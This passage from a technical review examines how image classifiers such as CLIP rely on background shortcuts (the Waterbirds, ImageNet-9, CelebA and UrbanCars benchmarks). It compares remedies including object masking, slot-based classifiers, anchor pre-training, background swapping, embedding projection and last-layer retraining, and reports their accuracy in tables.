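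FT-Dinosaur's masks are much less accurate than those of HQES. Rubinstein and colleagues measured how well the best-fitting mask overlapped each true object in synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects. The average overlap was 29.9% for FT-Dinosaur and 63.8% for HQES. FT-Dinosaur also needs a fixed number of slots, which the researchers set to five for the classification tests, however many objects an image contained.

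### Region selection is the bottleneck

The main results use two scoring rules. The first picks the region with the lowest average entropy across five CLIP models. Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, is low when a model puts most of its probability on one class, so this rule picks the region where the models' predictions are most confident on average. The second rule picks the region for which CLIP gives the true class the highest probability. It requires knowing the true class in advance, so it is useful only for finding where errors come from.

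| Masks | Selection | Waterbirds, worst group | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | UrbanCars, worst group | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole image | 83.6% | 91.9% | 87.2% | 17.6% |
| HQES | Entropy | 86.8% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 60.4% |
| HQES | True label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 68.0% |
| FT-Dinosaur | Entropy | 83.8% | 84.0% | 95.2% | 52.4% |
| FT-Dinosaur | True label | 92.1% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 57.7% |

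Selecting the region by the true label gives an optimistic bound because it can succeed without finding the object. If a strip of lake behind a waterbird makes CLIP answer "waterbird", the rule may pick the lake and count the image as correct. If CLIP guessed at random between two classes for each of three regions, the rule would fail only when all three guesses were wrong, so it would score 87.5% with no information about the object. UrbanCars has only two classes, so the 100% score on it may be inflated in this way.

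Rubinstein and colleagues could check for this bias on Waterbirds because correct outlines of the birds exist. The true-label rule picked something other than the bird in five of 100 randomly sampled images. Worst-group accuracy was 96.7% with the correct outlines and 96.0% with the rule. So 96.0% is a reasonable estimate of the worst-group accuracy CLIP could achieve on this test set if some other method always found the bird.

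These figures roughly separate errors in choosing the region from errors in the masks. With HQES masks and the entropy rule, isolation gains 3.2 points over the whole image. Choosing the region by the true label instead of the entropy rule adds 9.2 points, and replacing the HQES masks with correct outlines adds only 0.7. The main remaining problem on Waterbirds is therefore picking the bird from the separated regions, since separating it from the background is nearly solved. With FT-Dinosaur, the choice of region accounts for 8.3 points and mask quality for another 4.6.

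A simpler rule did worse than no isolation. It picked the region where a single CLIP model gave the highest probability to any class, and its worst-group accuracy was 78.6%. This is the failure in the earlier patch example, where the region a model classifies most confidently can be the water.

Oddly, the entropy and true-label rules are almost equally good at telling objects from other regions. On ImageNet photographs, a randomly chosen object region outscored a randomly chosen other region about 90% of the time under either rule. The rules probably differ in how their mistakes affect the final answer. The true-label rule usually still leads to the right answer when it picks the wrong region, but if the entropy rule picks a patch of lake behind a landbird, the models may confidently answer "waterbird".

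The entropy rule lowers accuracy on ImageNet-9, where CLIP already does well on whole images, but raises it by 8 points on UrbanCars and 42.8 points on ImageNet-D. The ImageNet-D gain is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because that set's images were chosen for being misclassified, and almost any change to them could turn some wrong answers into right ones.

### Slots as the classifier's input

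OCCAM uses slots only to draw masks. A classifier could instead take the slot vectors as input, which would be closer to the original aim of object-centric learning. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested whether such vectors are independent of one another. They trained four object-centric models on five sets of synthetic scenes, then gave one object in each scene an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape.

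When one object was altered, predictions about the others hardly changed, which suggests little leakage between slots. Predictions about the altered object often became much worse, and retraining the predictor on altered scenes didn't help much. Cropping the whole scene also damaged the models' ability to separate objects. However, the properties of objects in these scenes were independent of each other, so there was no spurious correlation to learn, and the experiment doesn't test whether a classifier would use a misleading neighbour.

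Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, tested slots on data that do contain shortcuts. They trained a small classifier on the slot vectors from a frozen FT-DINOSAUR model, which produced seven slots per image. They then gave Qwen3-VL, a chat model, a picture of each region and a description of the task, but not the label, and had it rank the slots by relevance. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

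| Input to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| One embedding of the whole image | 53.9% |
| All slots, in their original order | 47.8% |
| All slots, ranked by relevance | 55.5% |
| Only the top-ranked slots | 62.4% |
| Ranked slots, with all but the first swapped during training | 65.3% |

Separating the image into slots made the classifier less robust until the slots were ranked by relevance. Ranking improved the score by 7.7 points, but part of this gain may be unrelated to shortcuts. The classifier reads the slots as one long list, and in the original order the bird might be third in one image and sixth in the next. Ranking usually puts it first. Ranked slots scored only 1.6 points higher than the single embedding, which is within the variation between training runs.

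The last row shows the full Rank2Replace method, which keeps each training image's top-ranked slot and label but replaces the other six slots with those from a random image. A waterbird may then be paired with slots from a forest, so the lower slots no longer predict the label. On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy was 26 points higher than that of ordinary training on unranked slots. On CelebA, where the hair and the misleading cue belong to the same person, it reached only 60.9%, compared with 84.1% for a method that retrains the last layer on balanced groups.

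### Using discovered regions to rebalance the training data

Regions can also help without being isolated at all. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, used slots to find out which images are unusual, then trained an ordinary classifier on whole images. Their method, CoBalT, has two stages:

1. A model with slot attention separates each training image into regions. It matches each slot to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary of "concepts", which might correspond to water, bamboo or a type of bird.
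2. To build a training batch, the method repeatedly picks a concept at random, then a class within that concept, then an image of that class. It favours classes that are rare within the concept.

If concept $c$ contains $|T_{c,y}|$ images of class $y$, the probability of picking that class is

$$p_{c,y} = \frac{|T_{c,y}|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}|T_{c,y'}|^{-\lambda}}$$

Suppose the water concept contains 1,000 waterbirds and 50 landbirds. The method is equally likely to pick either class when $\lambda = 0$, but picks a landbird 95% of the time when $\lambda = 1$, which reverses the correlation within that concept.

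CoBalT needs no background labels. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training, and on UrbanCars it reached 80.0%, about 3 points above the best earlier method in the comparison. On ImageNet-9 it reduced the background gap only slightly, from 11.3 points with ordinary training to 10.9 (91.2% accuracy on Mixed-Same and 80.3% on Mixed-Rand). Resampling lets CoBalT pick the few landbirds over water in the Waterbirds training set more often, but it cannot supply the object-background combinations in ImageNet-9's random-background test that may never occur in the training images.

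Arefin and colleagues point out that CoBalT assumes different concepts occupy different parts of the image. They suspect this assumption limits its benefit on CelebA and on coloured digits, where the misleading colour covers the digit itself.

### A transformer that selects its own input

OCCAM relies on a ready-made segmentation model and never corrects its masks. The two-stage transformer of Aniraj and colleagues instead learns which region to keep while it learns to classify. Its first stage divides the whole image into a few parts plus a background, using only class labels and losses that encourage each part to have a consistent meaning across images. The model then merges the parts into one mask. The second stage classifies the patches inside this mask and cannot attend to any others.

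The mask is *hard*, meaning that each patch is either included or excluded. Training handles this choice the same way GroupViT does, so classification errors can be used to improve the mask.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 97.0%. Fine-tuning the same DINOv2 encoder without a mask gave 95.8%, so much of this accuracy comes from the pretrained encoder. Masking made a much larger difference on harder tasks. In the table, MetaShift is the earlier task with indoor cats and outdoor dogs. In Waterbird200, the model must identify 200 bird species against unfamiliar backgrounds.

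| Model | MetaShift, worst group | Waterbird200, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, no mask | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Two-stage model with four parts | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Without the second stage (late masking) | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| With soft masks | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| With one part and no part-shaping losses | 79.1% | 80.2% |

Removing the second stage eliminates most of the benefit, while making the mask soft reduces it much less. The last row concerns region selection, because without the losses that shape the parts, little in the first stage's training favors the animal over any other region that predicts the label.

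The number of parts matters too. The version described earlier, in which one part was indoor scenery, had eight parts instead of four and scored about 10 points lower on MetaShift. Excluding the scenery part and removing patches that fitted their part poorly raised its worst-group accuracy to 83.0%, but someone has to identify the part to exclude, by inspection or with validation data.

The gains extend beyond animal images. In chest X-rays, a drainage tube can reveal that a patient has already been treated for a collapsed lung. For the worst group, the model ranked a positive X-ray above a negative one 65.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for late masking and 72.0% when humans had marked the relevant area. On ImageNet-9, the background gap was 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for DINOv2, and accuracy on the original images was only 0.6 points lower.

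The second stage receives no background pixels, but the background can still influence its input. The first stage processes the water when it chooses the patches, and the shape of the mask could carry information about the class. Aniraj and colleagues note that selectors in earlier two-stage models learned to pass on class information through the mask when trained with only a classification loss.

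### Why an isolated object is not a test of CLIPpy

OCCAM and the two-stage transformer hide the background before they classify. CLIPpy's encoder processes the whole photograph first, so discarding its background locations afterwards is late masking. Because OCCAM hides the background first, its 96.0% is evidence that CLIP can usually recognise a bird from the bird's own pixels, but not that a model with good internal groups would ignore the water. OCCAM leaves CLIP itself unchanged, so CLIP would make the same mistakes as before if given the whole photograph.

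AlphaCLIP is an intermediate case because its input includes both a mask and the background. With HQES masks chosen by the true label, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 79.8% to 89.1%. This gain of 9.3 points is smaller than OCCAM's 12.4, although AlphaCLIP had more room to improve. Removing the background thus helped more than marking the bird, though part of OCCAM's advantage may again come from enlarging the bird.

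External masks also supply knowledge that a grouping model would have to learn itself. HQES was trained on outlined objects, and in Rank2Replace a chat model selects what is relevant. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) explains that it uses ready-made masks because, on natural images, models that learn from scratch both to divide the image and to represent its parts produce regions that do not match objects. CLIPpy avoids some of this problem by starting from DINO, but it still has to learn from captions which regions to name.

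The late-masking results may not apply to CLIPpy, because they come from encoders that were not trained to keep regions apart. CLIPpy's training may have reduced the leakage between regions. Using CLIPpy's own outline of the bird as an early mask would test this. If its accuracy on mismatched backgrounds rose sharply, its ordinary tokens must still contain misleading information about the scene.

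### The case for keeping the context

Janouskova and colleagues argue that not every link between an object and its background is spurious. The background is useful evidence when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden. For example, a bear whose facial markings are hidden may be identifiable only with help from its habitat. They therefore classify the object and the whole image separately and keep whichever answer has more support.

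Their method, RCOR, starts with a detector that draws boxes around objects of any kind and gives each box an *objectness* score $w_k$, which measures how much its content looks like a complete object. A classifier labels each crop with confidence $p_k$, and the method selects the crop $\hat{k}$ with the highest product $w_k p_k$. If $p_F$ is the classifier's confidence for the full image and $w_1$ is the highest objectness score, the crop's label wins when

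$$w_{\hat{k}}\,p_{\hat{k}} > w_1\,p_F$$

and the full image's label wins otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of SigLIP 2 with no additional training. ObjectNet contains objects photographed from varied angles and against varied backgrounds.

| Test set | Whole image | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
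| CounterAnimal, hard | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |

Combining the answers from the crop and the whole image beats the crop alone on all six sets and the whole image alone on five. Discarding the background lowers accuracy by 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the combination recovers the loss. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of background in CounterAnimal shrinks only from 9.5 to 8.3 points, so the method mostly raises accuracy on both.

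Some of the crop's losses come from the detector sometimes boxing the wrong object, rather than from missing context. An earlier paper, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024), gave the detector the true label as a prompt. An ImageNet classifier then scored 3.2 points higher on crops than on whole images. But on the subset of ImageNet where earlier corrections agree on the label, it scored 92.0% on both. The prompt probably helped most with images that show several objects, by revealing which one the label refers to, much as the true label does in OCCAM.

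Even with these label-guided boxes, SigLIP 2 lost 2.5 points on Hard ImageNet when given only the crop. Objects such as skis and seat belts can be hard to recognise without their surroundings.

Discarding the background works better than combining it with the object when a classifier has learned a strong shortcut. Janouskova and colleagues trained one classifier on whole images and another on crops. On Spawrious, the first scored 37.9%, the second 94.3%, and the two combined 83.0%. On a corrected version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% for whole images, 92.1% for crops and 91.4% for the combination.

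The rule fails when the misled classifier is confident, and strong shortcuts tend to make it confident. Suppose the landbird's crop has the highest objectness score in the image, 0.6, and the classifier is 70% sure of "landbird", which gives a product of 0.42. If the whole image makes the classifier 60% sure of "waterbird", multiplying by the same 0.6 gives 0.36, and the rule correctly chooses "landbird". If the water makes it 80% sure, the product is 0.48, and the rule chooses "waterbird".

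Context should help identify fungi, since many species grow only in certain habitats. On FungiTastic, a set of fungus photographs, a trained classifier scored 47.6% on whole images, 45.0% on crops and 48.2% with both. But in the 2024 experiments, combining two whole-image classifiers did as well as combining a whole-image classifier with a crop classifier (48.5% against 48.3%). The gain may therefore come from averaging out the errors of two models rather than from treating object and context separately.

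The 2024 paper also reports that the combination raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, from 18.6% to 37.8% on the same fungi. The 37.8% cannot be correct as described. The combined answer is always one of the two original answers, so its accuracy can be at most the sum of 18.6% for whole images and 16.9% for crops, or 35.5%. Perhaps the combined score uses a different kind of average. The 2025 paper describes the improvement on fungi as slight.

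Context can also come from outside the image. In another of the 2024 experiments, Janouskova and colleagues adjusted the classifier's predictions according to how often each species occurs in the recorded habitat. This raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3% for whole images and from 44.0% to 48.2% for crops. The crop classifier gained slightly more, perhaps because its predictions did not already reflect the habitat.

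## Experiments that retrain or correct the encoder

OCCAM cuts the bird out of each photograph and leaves CLIP unchanged. Other researchers have changed the encoder, its embeddings or the classifier on top so that the model can label the whole photograph correctly. Several of these methods reach a worst-group accuracy of about 90% on Waterbirds, so grouping needs to be compared with them.

### Anchor pre-training

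Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is close to the sum of an object part and a background part. They used this to retrain the image encoder in two stages:

1. Paste one bird onto $K$ random backgrounds, embed each composite with the original encoder, and average the embeddings. The average, rescaled to length one, is the bird's *anchor*.
2. Paste the same bird onto new random backgrounds, and train a copy of the encoder to give each composite an embedding close to the anchor.

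Let $f(x,b)$ be the original encoder's embedding of bird $x$ on background $b$, with a part $v_x$ from the bird and a part $v_b$ from the background. The average is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x,b_k) \approx v_x + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{b_k}$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds. That average is the same for every bird, so it can't favour either label. If $q_x$ is the anchor and $g$ the new encoder, the loss for one composite is

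$$L = 1 - \cos\big(g(x,b),\, q_x\big)$$

The loss is lowest when the encoder gives the bird the same embedding whatever is behind it.

Zaazou and Thomas used about 5,000 bird photographs and excluded every bird in the validation and test sets of Waterbirds. They tested the new encoder zero-shot, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has its usual background. As a control, they trained the encoder on the same kind of composites with the labels "landbird" and "waterbird" instead of anchors. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

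| Encoder | Classifier | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Anchor pre-training | Zero-shot | 72.1% | 59.1% |
| Original | Linear, 100% correlation | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Control | Linear, 100% correlation | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Anchor pre-training | Linear, 100% correlation | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The classifier on the original CLIP encoder does badly because the background perfectly predicts its training labels. After anchor pre-training, this correlation hardly matters. CLIP scores 91.8% when it is perfect and 92.1% when 5% of the training birds have unusual backgrounds.

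The control accounts for about 70% of CLIP's improvement with the linear classifier, so training on birds with random backgrounds provides much of the benefit. The anchors' added benefit depends on the starting model. With OpenAI's CLIP, anchor pre-training scored 91.1% and the control scored 87.4%. With a CLIP model trained on DataComp, anchor pre-training scored 91.8% and the control scored 63.6%.

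Averaging over many backgrounds also matters less than the derivation suggests. With $K = 1$, each bird's target is the embedding of a single composite, including whatever background it got, yet worst-group accuracy was still 87.1%, compared with 92.1% for $K = 16$. Most of the effect therefore comes from the second stage, which gives each bird the same target across many backgrounds.

The zero-shot gains are smaller, especially for SigLIP 2. Its average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.7%, but its worst group gained only 8.2 points. The linear classifier reaches 92.7% with the same encoder, so the image embeddings must contain enough information to separate the birds. The two class descriptions probably put the boundary between landbirds and waterbirds in the wrong place. CLIP's gains were similarly uneven. In a separate zero-shot test, anchor pre-training raised its accuracy from 76% to 94%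 for landbirds but only from 68% to 75% for waterbirds.

### Masks, natural photographs and lost scenery

Anchor pre-training needs outlines of the birds, but they don't have to be exact. Zaazou and Thomas degraded the masks in three ways and repeated the test of CLIP with a linear classifier:

| Mask | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact | 91.6% |
| Shrunk by 21 pixels, losing parts such as beaks and tails | 90.5% |
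| Expanded by 15 pixels, adding a rim of the original scenery | 89.9% |
| Rectangular box | 82.5% |

Boxes probably do worst because they include the most original scenery. This scenery stays the same in every composite of a bird, so averaging can't remove it from the anchor. The method also works with few outlines. With only 50 birds, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds in the second stage, worst-group accuracy stayed within 3 points of the result with the full set.

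Waterbirds is an easy test for this method because its images come from the same sources as the training composites, so Zaazou and Thomas also used natural photographs. They trained linear classifiers to tell apart the species in each of two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, again with a perfect correlation between species and background. Anchor pre-training raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders for both pairs.

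Anchor pre-training also helped with kinds of objects that were missing from its composites. In one test, every training car was on grass and every training truck was on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP encoder, even though the composites included no trucks.

Another experiment shows why tests on natural photographs are necessary. Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all landbirds and one for all waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but on the two CounterAnimal pairs it was 11.7% and 7.1%. An encoder can thus do well on Waterbirds after losing most of what it knew about birds. (Average accuracy on the two pairs was 23.1% and 14.7%. Lost information alone would not explain scores so far below the 50% expected from guessing.)

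The anchors preserve more knowledge about birds, but the encoder largely loses its ability to recognise scenes. Mean zero-shot accuracy over the 24 categories tested fell from 89% to 27%. It fell from 81% to 1% for oceans, from 93% to 0% for classrooms and from 92% to 1% for canyons. Accuracy fell less for categories with a distinct central object, such as igloos (93% to 81%) and windmills (97% to 70%).

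This loss is good evidence that the method removes background information from the embedding. It also makes the encoder unsuitable for tasks that need context, so a user who also wants to do those tasks would have to keep the original encoder.

Fine-tuning can also easily undo the robustness. When Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned the whole encoder on the correlated Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy fell sharply. They recommend keeping the encoder frozen and training only a classifier on top.

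### Swapping backgrounds in the training images

Anchor pre-training takes its backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes. The method of Roder and Schweighofer, called AutoBackSwap, gets them from the training images themselves:

1. A small network learns to separate foreground from background on a 16 × 16 grid. For Waterbirds, it learned from 287 hand-labelled images, which took one person a little over four hours to label.
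2. The network divides every training image into a bird and a background, and an image-completion model fills the hole where the bird was.
3. The method rotates, resizes and moves each bird, then pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. A classifier trains on the resulting composites.

The third step breaks the correlation even if every landbird was originally pictured on land, because about half of the landbirds get a background from a waterbird picture. The method needs class labels but not background labels.

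Roder and Schweighofer tested it with ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, rather than a vision-language model. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with and without training images of birds on unusual backgrounds.

| Training method | All training images | Usual backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
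| Earlier augmentation method with exact bird outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | above 92.7% | 92.2% |

Like anchor pre-training, AutoBackSwap does about as well with a perfect correlation as with a partial one. The quality of the filled-in backgrounds matters little, since filling the missing area with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

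Masks that were too small did much more harm than masks that were too large, unlike in anchor pre-training. A likely reason is that a small mask leaves parts of the bird in the extracted background. The method then pastes other birds onto that background, so a composite may contain pieces of both a landbird and a waterbird. Anchor pre-training avoids this problem by using separate scenes.

On the hardest many-to-many task of Spawrious, AutoBackSwap also raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% with ordinary training to 64.3%. But a large CLIP model scored 79.9% zero-shot on the same test images. CLIP never saw the Spawrious training set, so correcting for the spurious correlations in that set is of little use to a zero-shot model.

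### Removing the background from an embedding

Some corrections adjust an image's embedding without dividing the image into regions. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* (Dai and Joshi, 2024) removes whatever an image's embedding has in common with the embeddings of empty scenes.

Suppose the columns of a matrix $B$ are the embeddings of $m$ background photographs, and $v$ is the embedding of the image to classify. The corrected embedding is

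$$v_{\perp} = v - B(B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}v$$

The subtracted term is the linear combination of background embeddings that is closest to $v$, so the remainder is perpendicular to every background embedding. With a single background embedding $b$ of length one, the formula reduces to $v - (v\cdot b)\,b$.

An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how this can succeed or fail. The first number is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds, and the second measures the amount of water. A classifier answers "landbird" when the first number minus half the second is positive. A landbird over water has the embedding (0.3, 0.8), which gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the classifier answers "waterbird". If the embedding of an empty lake is (0, 1), the correction leaves (0.3, 0), and the classifier correctly answers "landbird".

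But CLIP may also associate an empty lake with waterbirds and place it at (−0.6, 0.8). The landbird still gets the right label after the correction, but removing the lake also removes the evidence for the waterbird. A waterbird on water moves from (−0.3, 0.8) to about (0.19, 0.14) and is labelled a landbird.

Something similar may explain why Dai and Joshi got poor results when they took the direction from text. CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.7%. It fell to 17.5% when they removed the embedding of a sentence describing the background as land or a body of water, and rose to 42.7% when they instead removed the embedding of one random scene photograph. They also found that "a photo of a camel" matched photographs of empty deserts better than photographs of empty pastures, so CLIP's text embeddings mix objects with their usual surroundings.

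The correction worked better with a linear classifier that had trained on ordinary Waterbirds images:

| Correction at test time | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| 20 random nature photographs removed from the embedding | 82.4% |
| The image's exact background removed from the embedding | 88.2% |
| Background erased from the image itself | 91.1% |

Removing the exact background from the embedding achieves 84% of the gain from erasing it in the image, so background and bird are largely separable even after pooling. But the method needs the right photographs and a suitable encoder. With CLIP's ResNet version, removing the 20 nature photographs raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.4 points.

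Other methods look for the background directions differently. RoboShot takes pairs of descriptions, such as "water background" and "land background", and subtracts the direction between them. It also strengthens the direction between "waterbird" and "landbird". DIAL uses a sparse autoencoder to find components of the embedding related to the background.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, express CLIP's embeddings in terms of 50 learned concepts, chosen so that each image depends strongly on only a few. Rebuilding the embeddings without the concepts that describe backgrounds improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Rebuilding them from all 50 concepts barely changed it (38.1% to 39.0%), so the gain comes from leaving out the background concepts.

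Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edit the encoder's weights instead. In the earlier formula for attention, a matrix $V$ determines what information one patch passes to another. A real transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own such matrix. Gentile and colleagues write each one as

$$V = \sum_i \sigma_i\, v_i u_i^{\top}$$

where $u_i$ is a direction that the head reads, $v_i$ is the direction that it writes, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. They find words whose embeddings match each $v_i$, use a language model to pick the directions that concern backgrounds, and set their $\sigma_i$ to zero. This needs no images or training. Removing the same number of random directions lowered worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 45.1%, so the choice of directions matters.

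The table compares zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas ran the two methods marked with an asterisk.

| Method | CLIP encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot* | ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 58.0% |
| DIAL* | ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 59.7% |
| Background concepts removed | ViT-B/32 | 38.1% | 60.7% |
| Whole attention heads removed | ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 68.0% |
| Directions within attention heads removed | ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 70.6% |
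| Anchor pre-training | ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 72.1% |

Only methods tested on the same encoder are directly comparable. Still, the best edit of CLIP's weights gains 22.7 points without training, while anchor pre-training gains 20.8 points and requires thousands of composites.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the encoder fixed and replaces the classifier on top with a new linear layer, trained on images in which every combination of label and background is equally common. Water then appears as often with landbirds as with waterbirds, so giving weight to water no longer helps the classifier.

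*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, by You, Min and colleagues, tested DFR on a vision-transformer version of CLIP. DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.9% with ordinary training to 89.7%, while average accuracy barely changed (97.6% and 97.8%). Zaazou and Thomas likewise report 91.3% for DFR with their CLIP model.

The embedding therefore still contains the information needed to recognise most of these birds, despite context leakage and pooling, but the classifier needs different weights to use it. In zero-shot classification, the embeddings of the class descriptions act as the classifier's weights, so DFR in effect replaces the descriptions with a classifier trained for one task.

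The encoder still limits what DFR can do. In experiments by You and colleagues with CLIP's ResNet-50, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to only 73.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 83.8%.

DFR also needs a group label for every image in its balanced set, and examples of every group. You et al. developed a method that avoids group labels. It first trains CLIP's final projection in the ordinary way and collects the training images that the model gets wrong, many of which are likely to break the correlation. It then adjusts the projection to move each of these images towards the centre of its own class and away from other classes. The method reached 88.2% on Waterbirds, 1.5 points below DFR.

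Images that break the correlation remain essential. If every landbird in the training data is on land, no subset can show them equally often on land and over water, and a search through the model's errors won't find landbirds over water either. This is why DFR's worst-group accuracy fell to 15.1% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment without unusual backgrounds. AutoBackSwap and anchor pre-training create the missing combinations.

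### When the misleading feature is on the object

Methods that paste or swap backgrounds assume that the misleading feature lies outside the object. This assumption does not hold in the CelebA hair task, where the misleading feature is gender, so a classifier can learn to answer "not blonde" whenever it recognises a man.

Pasting a blonde man onto different backgrounds doesn't separate his hair colour from his gender, because both stay the same in every image, so his anchor includes both. AutoBackSwap also leaves the proportion of blonde men unchanged, however well it separates people from backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge this limit, as do Roder and Schweighofer.

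A finer mask could separate the hair from the face, but hair length and style also suggest a person's gender and are visible in the same pixels as its colour. A classifier could therefore use the shortcut even with a perfect mask of the hair.

Corrections that don't depend on location can do much better. You and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 23.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with DFR, and 84.8% with their own method, which doesn't use group labels.

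Dai and Joshi used photographs of bald celebrities as the "background" to remove. A photograph of a bald man contains a face and signs of gender but no hair, so removing its embedding should leave mainly the hair. Removing the embedding of a bald celebrity of the same gender as the person in the image raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 83.9%. Removing the embeddings of one bald man and one bald woman from every image's embedding raised it to 79.4% and required no gender labels.

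Some of this gain is unrelated to gender, since removing the embedding of a meaningless string of letters and digits also raised worst-group accuracy, to 61.7%. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.6% with the matching bald photographs, so the correction may partly work by making the classifier predict "blonde" more often.

Zero-shot CLIP relies much less on this shortcut. Zhao and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 74.2% on CelebA before correction and 75.1% after removing the concepts they identified as spurious. The severe failures occur in classifiers that learned the correlation from CelebA's training images.

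Spatial methods can help when gender is the label and the background is the misleading feature, because changing the background can break the correlation. In another test by Zaazou and Thomas, models had to label people as men or women, with a kitchen or construction site behind them. (A larger CLIP model supplied the gender labels, based on appearance.) When gender and background were perfectly correlated in training, anchor pre-training raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 5.3% to 74.7%.

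### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in the information they need as well as in their results. The table includes CLIPpy for comparison.

| Remedy | Object outlines | Group labels | Images that break the correlation | Knowledge of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor pre-training | Yes, as few as 50 | No | No | That it is in the background |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough ones for a few hundred images | No | No | That it is in the background |
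| Removing directions or concepts | No | No | No | A description or example pictures |
| DFR | No | Yes | Yes | Which feature defines the groups |
| Method of You and colleagues | No | No | Yes | None |
| CLIPpy | No | No | No | A list of names that includes "background" |

CLIPpy's main advantages are that it needs no outlines and that the same training can be used for every later task, whereas anchor pre-training has to be repeated for each broad category, such as birds or vehicles.

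CLIPpy's zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 74.9% is not directly comparable to the 72.1% from anchor pre-training, because the two tests used different class names and obtained the label in different ways. The evidence for what caused the result is stronger for anchor pre-training, because its control used the same encoder and the same kind of images, while CLIPpy differed from its baseline in more than grouping.

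## Controlled experiments on context errors in segmentation

If a model labels a landbird over water as a waterbird, the label alone doesn't show whether the model found the bird. Segmentation models label every pixel, so it is easier to tell whether a model missed part of the bird or outlined the whole bird and mislabeled it. If good grouping were enough to make labels robust, models would seldom mislabel birds that they had outlined correctly.

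### Roads without cars

Evidence that segmentation depends on context predates CLIP. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed one object at a time from photographs and filled the hole with an image-completion network. They compared the output of UperNet, a segmentation model trained on ADE20K's masks, before and after each removal. Removing a car noticeably changed the model's accuracy on the road in 21% of cases and on the sidewalk in 22%.

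Some of the observed dependence on context was harmless. Removing a plant often changed the label of its pot, which is understandable because an empty pot looks like a trash can.

The pattern was similar in unedited photographs. For roads, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.86 in photographs with cars and 0.68 in those without. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. When Shetty and colleagues added images with objects removed to the training data, the scores on photographs without cars rose to 0.72 for roads and 0.46 for sidewalks. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because streets without cars are harder to segment for other reasons.

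### Right outline, wrong bird

Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, separated errors in naming an object from errors in outlining it. They turned Waterbirds into a segmentation task in which a network labels each pixel "landbird", "waterbird" or "background". They trained one version of the network on 615 images of each combination of bird and background. The other version trained on a set of almost the same size in which 95% of the birds had their usual background, leaving 62 landbirds over water and 62 waterbirds on land. They tested both versions on the same images, 642 of each combination.

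The researchers built a second dataset from COCO photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor and outdoor settings in place of land and water. It had 1,668 training images, again with a correlation of either 50% or 95%, and 125 test images for each combination of animal and setting.

They divided the pixels that truly belong to an animal into three categories. If $F$ is the set of these pixels, $y_i$ the true label of pixel $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one, the share with the wrong identity is

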